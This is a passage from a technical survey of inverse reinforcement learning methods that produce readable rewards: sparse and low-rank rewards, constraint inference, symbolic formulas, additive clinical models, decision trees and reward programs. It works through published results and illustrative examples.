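The other version assumes that the rewards at all time steps are weighted sums of the same few features, which the method must also find. If each step's rewards form a column of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank, which equals its number of nonzero singular values. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the singular values, known as the *nuclear norm*. The linear programme similarly replaces a count of nonzeros with a sum of sizes, and neither method is guaranteed in general to find the sparsest answer.

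When the policy is estimated from recorded demonstrations, small errors can destroy an exact pattern of zeros. Both versions then require the rewards to fit the estimated policy only within error bounds, which tighten as the amount of data grows.

The experiments used a 5 × 5 grid and episodes of 50 steps. In the first, the true reward changed five times:

| Trajectories | Switches found (true number 5) | Agreement with the true intervals |
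|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

An agreement of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. With too little data, the algorithm missed switches but never reported false ones. That is a reasonable way to fail, but eight million trajectories for 25 cells is far more than anyone could record from a person or an animal.

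In the second experiment, the features were a home cell and a water cell, and their weights drifted over time. Minimizing the nuclear norm recovered both features, but only after Shehab and colleagues rotated the answer to line up with the true ones. They had to rotate it because "home plus water" and "home minus water" span the same rewards as "home" and "water". A user without the true features would have to find a readable combination by hand.

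They then gave the learned rewards to new agents in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. They scored each resulting policy by the log-likelihood it assigned to optimal behaviour under the true reward. With barriers, their reward scored −1.252, close to the true reward's −1.250. An existing method for drifting rewards scored −1.355, and maximum-entropy IRL with a fixed reward scored −1.324. Both did worse than keeping the policy from the original grid, which scored −1.285. With sticky cells, their reward scored −1.244 against −1.222 for the true reward, again the best of the learned rewards.

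### Inferring what is forbidden

Sometimes most of the reward is already known but doesn't explain why the expert takes a detour. For example, a delivery robot is rewarded for arriving quickly but never uses the shortest corridor. *Constraint inference* methods explain the detour by adding a penalty for forbidden states or actions to the known reward. The penalty is sparse and has only two values, 0 for what is allowed and minus infinity for what is not.

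Constraint inference methods usually fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints. They need a known reward because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model. With a set C of constraints, each permitted trajectory has probability

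p(trajectory) = exp(return) / Z(C),

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(return) over all permitted trajectories. The returns of the demonstrations are fixed, so a constraint can make them more probable only by reducing Z(C). The selection rule follows directly: forbid whatever removes the most probability from the model's predictions without ruling out a single demonstration.

Left unrestricted, this rule would forbid everything the expert did not do. One remedy is to penalize the size of the constraint set, as in the objective given in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where the weight α plays the same role as λ. But the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of candidate constraints. Scobee and Sastry instead add one state, action or feature at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They prove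 that two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and that the guarantee for larger sets never falls below about 63%.

The algorithm stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by no more than a threshold d. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, here those of the recorded and predicted trajectories. If a constraint removes a fraction m of the predicted trajectories, the probability of every remaining one rises by a factor of 1/(1 − m), and the divergence falls by −log(1 − m). With d = 0.1, the threshold Scobee and Sastry chose, the algorithm adds a constraint only if more than 9.5% of the predicted trajectories violate it.

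Suppose the model predicts that the delivery robot will take the corridor 60% of the time, a yard 30%, a ramp 9% and a tunnel 1%. The demonstrations use only the yard and the ramp. Forbidding the corridor improves the fit by −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92, so the algorithm adds that constraint. The tunnel's predicted share then rises to 2.5%, but forbidding it would improve the fit by only 0.025, so the algorithm stops. The tunnel may well be off limits too, but the demonstrations provide little evidence either way, because the model predicts that the robot would rarely use the tunnel even if it were allowed.

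The same thing happened in Scobee and Sastry's own test, a 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations. The algorithm found a forbidden feature, action and state, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that no agent heading for the bottom-right corner would make. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it fitted the data closely but added many constraints that did not exist.

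They also applied the algorithm to other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room, with and without an obstacle on the floor. They obtained the known reward by running ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on the walks without the obstacle, which is a practical way to get one. The algorithm then detected the obstacle in the middle of the room from the other walks, but it also flagged three empty cells.

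In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement of a known reward and allow experts to have different preferences. They assume K types of expert, each with its own weights on a shared list of features, and one set of forbidden states that applies to all experts. The algorithm alternates between estimating which type produced each demonstration, updating the weights for each type, and adding constraints. To choose a constraint, it tries forbidding each state that no expert visited and selects the one that most increases the likelihood of all the demonstrations. It stops when the gain is no larger than a threshold.

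On a 5 × 5 grid, its mean squared error in identifying forbidden cells was 0.027. A later version of Scobee and Sastry's method had an error of 0.25, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses a neural network to represent the constraints, had an error of 0.36. If each cell is either right or wrong, an error of 0.027 means that fewer than one of the 25 cells is wrong on average, and 0.25 means that about six are.

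Modelling several types of expert explains little of this gain. When Shah and colleagues restricted their algorithm to one type of expert on data from two, its error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for the full version. This difference was smaller than the spread between runs. Separating the types did fit the demonstrations slightly better.

In another test, one expert preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm forbade the water, but also several harmless cells that neither expert had visited. It also gave water a negative weight for both experts, so it both penalised and forbade the water cells.

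Which states are forbidden depends heavily on the threshold, which Shah and colleagues report usually ranges from 0.01 to 2. For a single type of expert, a threshold of 0.01 forbids a state if the model predicted that at least 1% of trajectories would pass through it, while a threshold of 2 forbids it only if the model predicted at least 86%. A user with no independent knowledge of the constraints has little basis for choosing a threshold within this range.

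### Where these methods stop working

All of these methods require a model of how actions change the state, and most enumerate every state. The linear programme also requires the expert's action in every state, including those the expert never visits. When states are continuous, it is impossible to list all the optimality constraints. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the usual adjustments: check the constraints at a sample of states, build the reward from a fixed set of features, and turn the constraints into penalties in case no combination of those features makes the expert optimal. A sparse solution then has few features with nonzero weights, but the reward may still be nonzero in every state.

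In Scobee and Sastry's constraint inference method, the probabilities are exact only if each action has a single possible outcome. Their algorithm cannot find a rule that even one demonstration breaks, so it cannot learn a speed limit from drivers who occasionally exceed it. Shah and colleagues' version also handles only absolute prohibitions, and it requires the user to specify the number of expert types in advance.

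Even with perfect data on a small problem, the sparsest reward may not be the expert's. Suppose cell 1 of the corridor contains a puddle, and the expert's reward is −1 there, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. This is the third row of the solution table, and the programme returns it only if λ is between 1.8 and 2. The optimality constraints would prevent the penalty from removing the −1 if that made another action strictly better than the expert's. But moving right is best with or without the −1, so a λ just below 5.42 leaves only the reward at the goal.

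The two rewards lead to the same behavior until a door is opened between cell 1 and cell 4. The goal is then two steps from cell 2 in either direction. The expert would go through cell 3 and avoid the puddle. A robot with the sparser reward has no preference, so if it breaks ties at random, it will walk through the puddle half the time.

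## Short formulas and decision trees over state features

A method that gives every state its own reward cannot handle a running robot, whose joint angles and speeds never repeat exactly. With continuous states, a readable reward has to be a rule over features of the state, such as a speed or a blood pressure. Researchers have tried weighted sums of a few products, formulas of any form, one curve per feature, and decision trees. Formulas and curves usually give nonzero rewards in almost every state and take a continuous range of values, so only a tree with one number per leaf gives a discrete reward.

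### Choosing a dozen products from a thousand

The classic weighted sum of features works only if somebody has chosen good features. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) automates this choice for simulated walking and running robots. The method takes recorded state sequences and a simulator, and returns a formula with 10 to 20 terms.

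The candidate terms for the formula are the state variables and all products of two or three of them, including squares and cubes. HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, has 17 state variables, which gives 17 + 153 + 969 = 1,139 candidates. Fitting that many weights to 150 recorded runs would overfit badly, so the method first narrows them to a shortlist.

Ideally, the shortlist would contain the candidates that best predict each run's true return, but the true return is hidden. Baimukashev and colleagues use a stand-in. In the maximum-entropy model, the log-probability of a run is its return minus a constant, so an estimate of how probable each run is can replace the missing return. They compute this estimate from the recordings:

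log P(run) = log P(s₁) + Σₜ [log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)].

The probabilities on the right come from *kernel density estimation*, which puts a small bump of probability on every recorded state and adds up the bumps. A run that passes through common states in a common order gets a high label.

The method then examines the candidates one at a time. It totals the candidate's values over each run and measures how strongly these totals correlate with the labels. The measure is the F-statistic,

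F = (n − 2) r² / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation and n is the number of runs. With 150 runs, a correlation of 0.3 gives an F of about 14.6, and a correlation of 0.1 gives about 1.5. The candidates with the highest F go into the formula. Maximum-entropy IRL then fits their weights in 50 rounds.

With 1,139 candidate features, some will correlate with the labels by chance. Even if all were useless, about 11 would pass a test at the 1% level, and the final HalfCheetah formula has only 12 terms. To guard against this, Baimukashev and colleagues add noise, cross-validate, and mix in runs from a barely trained policy, which they label with values from the bottom tenth of the expert's range. Features that distinguish skilled from unskilled running therefore rank higher. The ranking does pick out useful features, since features drawn at random from the same candidates led to a negative return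 on HalfCheetah.

A more basic weakness is that the labels measure how typical a run is, and an unusually good run may be untypical. The density estimates are also rough, because each pair of consecutive HalfCheetah states contains 34 numbers and 150 runs cover such a large space thinly. Because the method examines candidate features one at a time, it can shortlist two that are nearly identical and miss one that matters only in combination with another. Baimukashev and colleagues leave such interactions to the later fitting of weights, but that step can only reweight features that made the shortlist.

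### Reading the HalfCheetah formula

For HalfCheetah, the method returned this reward:

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ − 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

Each variable is standardised, so 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above average. The formula uses 11 of the 17 variables. Baimukashev and colleagues identify s₈ as forward speed and describe s₉, s₂ and s₁₆ as angular velocities, but a reader needs the simulator's list of variables to interpret the other seven.

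| Terms | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| 1.59s₈ | Pays for speed above average and charges for speed below it |
| (−0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ | Raises or lowers the rate paid for speed, depending on what the body is doing |
| (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ | Pays when s₆ and the bracket have the same sign and charges otherwise |
| −1.24s₉² | Charges for any departure of s₉ from its average, in either direction |
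| 1.03s₁₀²s₅ | Pays when s₅ is above average and charges when it is below, more steeply the further s₁₀ is from average |
| 0.57s₁s₃ | Pays when s₁ and s₃ are both above or both below average |

The hidden reward function rewarded the expert for moving forward and penalized strong torques. The first term of the formula clearly reflects the reward for distance. The formula cannot include the torque penalty because torque is not among the state variables, so at best it can approximate that penalty through the movements that torque produces.

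The formula does not support Baimukashev and colleagues' view that the negative coefficients on s₂ and s₁₆ reflect this approximation. The variable s₁₆ appears only in the term −0.06s₁₆s₈. When the robot runs faster than average, this term lowers the reward for positive values of s₁₆ and raises it for negative ones. When the robot runs slower than average, the term does the reverse. A penalty on effort would lower the reward for both positive and negative values, as −1.24s₉² does. The variable s₂ likewise appears only in products with s₆, so its effect also changes sign.

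Because the formula includes products of features, the effect of one feature on the reward can depend on the values of others. With everything else at its average, an extra standard deviation of speed adds 1.59 to the reward. If s₁₁ is instead three standard deviations below average, the same extra speed lowers the reward, since 1.59 − 0.57 × 3 = −0.12.

Products of three variables also grow quickly outside the range of the demonstrations. At s₁₀ = 3 and s₅ = 2, the term 1.03s₁₀²s₅ is about 18.5, more than ten times the reward for one standard deviation of speed. An expert may never reach such a state, but a learner can while exploring, and nothing in the demonstrations supports so large a reward there.

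### Editing it

Baimukashev and colleagues tested whether a person can change the robot's behaviour by changing the formula. They trained one new policy with the coefficient on s₈ doubled and another with it halved. The expert's average forward velocity was 0.12. The policy with the doubled coefficient averaged 0.17, and the other averaged 0.09.

Both changes went in the expected direction, and no one could get such predictable results by adjusting a single weight in a neural network. The test was small, though, and velocity varied a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.18 for the fast policy and 0.08 for the slow one. The edited policies were also compared with the expert, although the natural baseline is a policy trained on the unedited formula. That policy earned a lower return than the expert, so it may have been slower too. If it was, halving the coefficient had less effect than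 the figures suggest.

An engineer also can't tell from the formula how much to change the coefficient. Doubling it raised the velocity by about 40%, and halving it lowered the velocity by 25%. To get a velocity of 0.15, the engineer would have to choose a coefficient, train a policy, measure its speed and try again.

### Searching over expressions

A list of candidate products leaves out many simple rules. For example, the reward "minus the distance to the dock" is −|x − d| for a robot at position x and a dock at position d, which no sum of products up to third order can equal. Adding absolute values, ratios and thresholds would make the list far too long to rank item by item. *Symbolic regression* avoids this by building expressions from parts during the search.

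An expression is a small tree, with operations such as + or × at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. A typical search starts with random expressions, scores them, and makes new ones from the best by swapping branches or changing an operation. Another version trains a neural network to generate expressions and rewards it for the ones that score well. The user can discard the network once the search has produced a formula. Most searches also penalise length, since a longer expression can nearly always fit a little better.

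The number of possible expressions grows very fast with the number of operations. With 17 variables, four two-input operations, and no constants, there are 157,216 ways to write an expression with two operations and about 27 million with three, though many are equivalent. The search therefore needs a score that is quick to compute. Training an agent on each candidate reward would be the most relevant test and the slowest. Scoring an expression by how well it separates the expert's steps from a learner's is much faster, but the score then depends on the learner, as a discriminator's output does.

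A short expression can also be hard to read. The ratio x/(x + 0.001) is close to 1 for most values of x, but its magnitude grows without limit near x = −0.001. If no demonstration passes through that point, nothing in the search penalizes the ratio for this. Different runs of a random search can return quite different expressions with nearly equal scores.

### One curve per feature

Doctors in intensive care do not want blood pressure to be as high as possible. They want it within a range, which a weighted sum of raw measurements cannot express, because each weight makes more of something either always better or always worse. A *generalised additive model* replaces each weight with a curve:

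r(s) = f₀ + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f_D(s_D).

Each curve depends on one feature, so a reader can plot and inspect each one separately. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) used such a model to infer what clinicians aim for when they treat patients with dangerously low blood pressure.

The method applies the reward to the patient's predicted next state instead of the current one. A doctor gives a drug because of what the patient's blood pressure will be in two hours, and the reward should describe that outcome. The method therefore needs a model that predicts the effect of each possible treatment, and it has to learn that model from hospital records because nobody can experiment on the patients.

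Such records are misleading because sicker patients get stronger drugs and also do worse, which can make the drugs look harmful. Chang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each record by how common the treatment is overall, divided by how likely a clinician was to choose it for that patient. If clinicians give a high dose in 10% of all cases but in 50% of severe cases, the record of a severe case treated with a high dose gets a weight of 0.2. The correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

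The remaining steps follow AIRL, with two changes. The discriminator compares the predicted results of the policy's treatments with the recorded states, and its reward and shaping term are additive models instead of ordinary neural networks. At the end, the user keeps the reward's curves.

Chang and colleagues used records of 9,404 stays in intensive care, divided into two-hour windows. Clinicians could give fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) or both, each at one of four levels including none. The reward had 29 curves for measurements that change over time. For comparison, they trained a linear reward in the same way:

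| Measurement | Additive reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | Rises above 65, falls after 100 | Rises modestly |
| Lactate in the blood | Drops sharply above 2 | Rises |
| Consciousness (Glasgow Coma Scale) | Rises with consciousness | Falls with consciousness |
| Systolic blood pressure | Low for low pressure, high and flat even around 200 | Falls as pressure rises |
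| Oxygen in the blood | Drops just above 100, but high below 80 | Opposite trend |

The first two additive curves match a reward that clinicians designed by hand for the same problem. Several coefficients in the linear reward have clinically implausible signs, including one that gives a higher reward when patients are less conscious. Chang and colleagues suggest that a straight line cannot fit a preference for mid-range values, so the model compensates by reversing the signs of correlated features.

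The additive reward has faults too. Its curves reward a systolic pressure of 200 and very low oxygen, both of which are dangerous. Chang and colleagues call these artefacts and attribute the high reward for extreme pressure to the software, which builds the curves from small decision trees whose output stays constant beyond the range of the data. Their explanation is plausible, but they could identify these faults only because medicine already has guidelines. On a less familiar task, a reader would find it hard to tell an artefact from a surprising fact about the expert.

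The policies trained on the two rewards each chose the clinicians' recorded treatment about 75% of the time, even though the one trained on the linear reward prescribed only fluids, never vasopressors. Much of this accuracy came from a term that keeps the policy close to a clone of the clinicians early in training. Without that term, the additive version's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 12.9%.

Reversed signs can occur even when the true reward is linear. Chang and colleagues also ran tests in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where they could set the true reward themselves. In one test with a discount factor of 0.5, the linear method learned a glucose weight with the wrong sign, yet its policy earned 0.343 against the expert's 0.345. A single weight is the easiest kind of reward to read, but this one would have misled readers about whether the true reward rises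 or falls with glucose.

### Trees and conjunctions

Some preferences depend on a combination of circumstances. For example, a driver may like to go fast, except in the right-hand lane. A weighted sum of "fast" and "in the right-hand lane" cannot express this, and neither can one curve per feature, because the value of speed depends on the lane. Adding the *conjunction* "fast and in the right-hand lane" as a feature lets the reward function capture the exception.

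A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the state, and each leaf holds one reward value. A state must match every test result on the path to a leaf, so each leaf is automatically a conjunction. The reward is *piecewise constant*, meaning it is the same for all states in a leaf and jumps at the boundaries between leaves.

Ordinary methods for growing a decision tree need examples with known answers, but in IRL nobody knows the reward of any state. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) uses a method that works around this problem by alternating between two steps. The user supplies demonstrations, a model of the environment and a long list of simple yes/no features.

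1. The *optimisation step* finds a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and is as close as possible to constant within each leaf of the current tree.
2. The *fitting step* grows a new tree to predict these rewards from the yes/no features, and its leaves become the features for the next optimisation.

In the row of four cells, for example, the expert always moves right. Suppose that moving right must be better than moving left by at least 1 in every cell. The first tree is a single leaf, so the optimisation step makes the rewards as equal as this requirement allows. The resulting rewards for cells 1 to 4 differ from their average by −0.45, 0.05, −0.30 and 0.70.

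The fitting step then picks the question that best separates high rewards from low ones. "Is this cell 4?" leaves a squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.52 for "Is this cell 1?" and 0.62 for "Is this in the left half?", so the tree splits on cell 4. In the next optimisation step, a reward with one value in cell 4 and another everywhere else meets all the requirements exactly, as long as the value in cell 4 is at least 1.24 higher. The tree needs no further splits, and the dense, four-valued reward from the first pass has been reduced to a single goal at cell 4.

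Levine and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway with two kinds of driver. The "lawful" driver goes fast but not in the right-hand lane, and the "outlaw" goes fast except near police cars. The list of features included many that had nothing to do with either rule. These are the results for the lawful driver:

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from expert's feature averages | Average speed |
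|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| Tree method | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosted trees, given a relevant speed feature first | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Boosted trees | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning (linear) | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method (linear) | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

The linear methods drove only slightly faster than the minimum speed of 1. Adding boosted trees, small trees that supply extra features to a linear reward, barely helped. These trees learn to separate the expert's path from the current policy's, and with so many irrelevant features they can do this in ways unrelated to the driver's rule. The optimisation step of Levine and colleagues covers every state on the highway, so a feature also has to fit the states off the two paths.

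The third row shows that summary figures can mislead. After starting with a relevant speed feature, the boosted trees matched the lawful driver's average speed to three decimal places, but videos showed their policy sometimes speeding in the right-hand lane. The corresponding outlaw policy often sped past police cars. The tree method's average speed was slightly further off, but its feature averages were much closer to the expert's. It still predicted more than a fifth of the actions wrongly, so the evidence that it found the right rules is good but not conclusive.

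Levine and colleagues point out that a reward made from named features applies in any environment where the basic features are well defined. For example, "fast and near a police car" means the same on a new highway, but a list of rewards for numbered cells would be useless there.

Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also build conjunctions, but they use Bayesian methods to infer both the set of conjunctions and the weights. Their reward is a weighted sum in which several conjunctions can apply at once, so it does not have to fit into a single tree.

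A year after introducing the tree method, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) moved away from it in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They represented the reward as a flexible nonlinear function that can be learned from imperfect demonstrations. Their method gives each feature a relevance score, which shows which features the reward depends on but not how.

### Trees in intensive care

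Before Chang and colleagues tried curves, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used a decision tree as the reward in AIRL to infer clinicians' goals in treating low blood pressure. Adversarial training needs gradients, and an ordinary tree has none because its output jumps. They therefore used a *differentiable* tree, which replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition, so the reward is only approximately piecewise constant.

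This kind of tree cuts every feature into ranges and has a leaf for each combination of ranges. With one cut per feature, five features give 32 leaves, but the 29 measurements that Chang and colleagues used would give 2²⁹, or about 537 million. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez therefore used only five features. Chang and colleagues report 64% performance for their tree, against 71% for a deep neural network. A tree built one split at a time, as in the method of Levine and colleagues, avoids this exponential growth in leaves because it splits only where a split helps.

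Bewley and Lecue, and Kalra and Brown, have also trained reward trees, but from comparisons, in which a person judges which of two recorded behaviours is better. We can infer little from their results about learning from demonstrations, because a comparison directly ranks two behaviours, even if both are bad, while a demonstration shows only what the expert chose to do.

### How many terms or leaves a person can follow

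The evidence that people can understand these rewards is mostly indirect. Baimukashev and colleagues report that their formulas have 10 to 20 parameters, compared with 609 in each adversarial network, and they interpret one formula themselves. Chang and colleagues compare their curves with clinical guidelines. A stronger test would be to give people the reward and ask them to predict which of two situations it scores higher, or what an agent trained on it will do.

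How hard a reward is to read depends more on how its terms interact than on how many it has. Of the 12 terms in the HalfCheetah formula, ten combine at least two variables, and even the people who produced it interpreted one term as a penalty for effort, although its sign keeps changing. A reward with 29 separate curves is much longer, but a reader can study one curve at a time. The best state is the one where every curve is at its highest, if such a state is possible. A reader cannot tell this from the curves alone, because they do not show which measurements tend to move together.

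Checking a tree's reward for one state is much easier than understanding the whole tree. In a balanced tree with 32 leaves, a reader answers five questions to find the reward for a given patient. The reader has to look at all 32 leaves to find which patients get the highest reward, and compare leaves from different branches to see what oxygen contributes overall.

A single tree is especially awkward when the reward is a sum of separate considerations. Suppose a patient's reward is 1 point for adequate blood pressure plus 1 point for having both normal oxygen and normal lactate. Two small trees whose outputs are added can express this, one with a single question and the other with two. A single tree has to repeat the second set of questions under each answer to the first, which takes five questions and six leaves. With ten independent yes/no considerations, a sum needs ten terms, while a single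 tree needs 1,024 leaves.

The right form depends on how the expert combines considerations. If they add up, curves are shorter and clearer. If one consideration changes the meaning of another, as the lane does for speed, a few conjunctions can represent that interaction, which no set of curves can. It is rarely clear from the demonstrations in advance which case applies, so it is sensible to fit both forms and look closely at the situations where they disagree.

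### When the input is an image

All these methods rely on each input having a meaning of its own, which a pixel lacks because its brightness may come from the robot in one frame and from the floor in the next. Baimukashev and colleagues list images as a limitation of their method. Chang and colleagues expect additive models to do badly on images because recognising an object depends on many pixels at once.

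Raw pixels are poor inputs for short formulas and decision trees. A grey image of 84 × 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs, which can form about 59 billion products of up to three pixels. A tree could test one pixel at a time, but to recognise a goal that can appear anywhere in the image, it would need a separate set of branches for each position.

Baimukashev and colleagues propose to learn features first with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the image. A formula over those numbers could be very short. However, the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct images, so a single number may mix the robot's position with the floor's colour, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a weight of 1.59 on it. A small object that is very important to the task, such as a warning light, may also be lost in the compression because it covers so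 few pixels.

Engineers can instead train a detector to output features that people have names for, such as the robot's position or the distance to the nearest car, and define the reward on those features. The formula or tree is then readable again, but only as reliable as the detector. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a police car, the agent will slow down near the shadow, even though the rule "slow down near police cars" looks correct.

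## Rewards written as programs

A formula or a decision tree only combines features of the current state. A program can also count past events, read a written instruction and call other functions, so one line of code can express a rule such as "picking up the key earns a reward, unless the door is already unlocked". There are two ways to learn such a program from demonstrations. Either a person writes the code and an algorithm finds the numbers in it, or a language model writes both the code and the numbers.

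### A program with blanks

Zhou and Li (2022), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, assume that an engineer knows which events matter in a task but not how much reward each should earn. The engineer therefore writes a program and leaves the amounts blank. In DoorKey, the simplest of their three tasks, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In Python-like notation, the program is:

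```
def reward(history):
    event = pred(history)
    if event == "reach_goal":
        return ?1
    if event == "unlock_door":
        return ?2
    if event == "close_door":
        return 0 if ?3 * count("close_door") + ?2 < 0 else ?3
    if event == "pick_up_key":
        return 0 if count("unlock_door") > 0 else ?4
    if event == "drop_key":
        return 0 if count("unlock_door") > 0 else ?5
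    return 0
```

`pred` identifies what the agent has just done, `count` returns how many times an event has happened so far, and ?1 to ?5 are the blanks.

The blanks are easy to fill badly. Suppose that picking up the key earns 0.3, dropping it loses 0.2, unlocking the door earns 0.5 and reaching the goal earns 1. Finishing the task earns 1.8 before discounting. An agent that picks up the key and drops it again gains 0.1 each time, so after 50 rounds it has earned 5 without going near the door.

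To rule out such values, the engineer also writes constraints. A longer version of the paper, Zhou and Li (2021), lists five for this program, including these four:

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No blank exceeds ?1 | Reaching the goal earns the most |
| ?3, ?4 and ?5 do not exceed ?2 | Unlocking the door comes next |
| ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 | Picking up and dropping an unused key never makes a profit |
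| ?3 ≤ 0 | Closing the door never earns anything |

The other constraint should keep the penalty for closing the door small, but its published form, ?2 + ?3 ≤ 0, makes the penalty at least as large as the reward for unlocking. The condition in the "close_door" line is then true from the first time the agent closes the door, so the agent never receives the penalty unless the two amounts are exactly equal. The sign is probably a misprint for ≥. A reader can find this mistake in a few minutes, which is a good reason to prefer short programs.

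Zhou and Li do not print the values that their method learned. With illustrative values that satisfy the constraints, including the corrected one, the program becomes:

```
def reward(history):
    event = pred(history)
    if event == "reach_goal":
        return 1
    if event == "unlock_door":
        return 0.5
    if event == "close_door":
        return 0 if -0.1 * count("close_door") + 0.5 < 0 else -0.1
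    if event == "pick_up_key":
        return 0 if count("unlock_door") > 0 else 0.2
    if event == "drop_key":
        return 0 if count("unlock_door") > 0 else -0.3
    return 0
```

This reward is sparse over states and takes only six values. The agent loses 0.1 reward each of the first five times it closes the door and nothing after that. The limit is there because an agent that kept losing reward at the door early in training might learn to avoid it.

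### Inferring the values

Let l be a completed program and l(τ) the total reward it gives to a trajectory τ. Zhou and Li use the maximum-entropy model:

p(τ | l) = p(τ) exp(l(τ)) / Z,

where p(τ) is the probability of τ under the environment's dynamics alone, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They look for values that make this distribution match the demonstrations.

A neural network f acts as the program's opponent. For each step, it helps to estimate the probability that the step came from the expert:

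D = exp f / (exp f + exp l).

This is AIRL's discriminator with exp l in place of the policy's action probability. Training adjusts f to make D high on the expert's steps and low on the agent's. It adjusts the program in the opposite direction, to maximise

J(l) = E[Σ log D] over trajectories from p(τ | l) + E[Σ log(1 − D)] over the demonstrations.

Gradient descent cannot maximise J directly, because the program's if-conditions make its output jump as the blanks change. Zhou and Li instead keep a normal distribution q over the values of the blanks and maximise

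E[J(l)] + H(q) + E[log p(l | c)],

with both averages taken over programs drawn from q. The entropy H(q) keeps the distribution from narrowing too early. The last term represents the constraints c, since p(l | c) is the same for every program that satisfies them and zero for the rest. Taken literally, this term is always minus infinity, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every value. In practice, the method only adds a penalty when the mean of q breaks a constraint.

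Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the agent and record its trajectories.
2. Train the agent a little further on the program with the mean values in its blanks.
3. Draw 16 sets of values from q and calculate the reward each gives to the recorded trajectories.
4. Update f to separate the expert's steps from the agent's.
5. Shift q towards the sets of values with the highest J.

Computing J exactly would require new trajectories for each of the 16 programs, so the method reuses the agent's trajectories and weights each by exp(l(τ)) divided by the agent's probability of producing it. For example, the filled-in program gives 1.7 to a direct run to the goal and 0.7 to a run that stops after unlocking the door. If the agent is equally likely to produce either run, they get 73% and 27% of their combined weight. At the end, the user keeps the program with the mean values and discards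 the network.

### How much the demonstrations contribute

Demonstrations give little evidence about some of the blanks. Every successful run in DoorKey unlocks the door once and reaches the goal once, so moving 0.1 from ?1 to ?2 doesn't change the undiscounted total reward of any successful run or the relative probabilities of those runs. How the reward is split between the two blanks depends mostly on the constraints and on runs that fail.

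Zhou and Li tested this indirectly by filling the blanks with random values that satisfy the constraints. In a large version of DoorKey, agents learned faster from these random programs than from the environment's own reward for reaching the goal, though the inferred values worked best. Much of the benefit there came from the engineer's choice of events and constraints. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to search several rooms and the program has eight blanks. Random values did worse there than the environment's own reward and only the inferred ones helped, which suggests that demonstrations matter more when there are more values to infer.

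The method needs few demonstrations. In DoorKey and KeyCorridor, one demonstration worked as well as ten, and the hardest task, ObstructedMaze, needed about six. The method also worked in DoorKey without any constraints, but agents then learned only about as fast as they did from the environment's own reward.

A follow-up, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022), shows how sensitive training can be to individual values. Zhou and Li began with hand-picked values for eight blanks in a KeyCorridor task. Raising one from 0 to 0.1 and lowering another from 0.1 to 0 improved the agents' results, and values inferred from demonstrations improved them further.

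Writing the program can be hard work. The one for ObstructedMaze has more than 40 lines. Whenever the agent unlocks a door, the program cancels all the rewards since the last unlocking and assigns new ones to the steps that helped, such as opening the box that contained the key. Zhou and Li say their next goal is to reduce this effort.

### GRACE: a language model writes the program

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, pass the writing to a language model. The method starts with expert trajectories and trajectories from an agent that acts at random, then works as follows:

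1. The language model reads a sample of the trajectories and writes a first set of Python reward functions. They should give high values to expert states and low values to the others, which serve as negative examples.
2. The search scores each function. This score is its *fitness*.
3. It picks functions to improve, called parents, with probability proportional to exp(fitness).
4. The language model receives a parent's source code, a sample of states that it misjudged and the rewards it gave them. It then writes a corrected version, known as a *mutation*.
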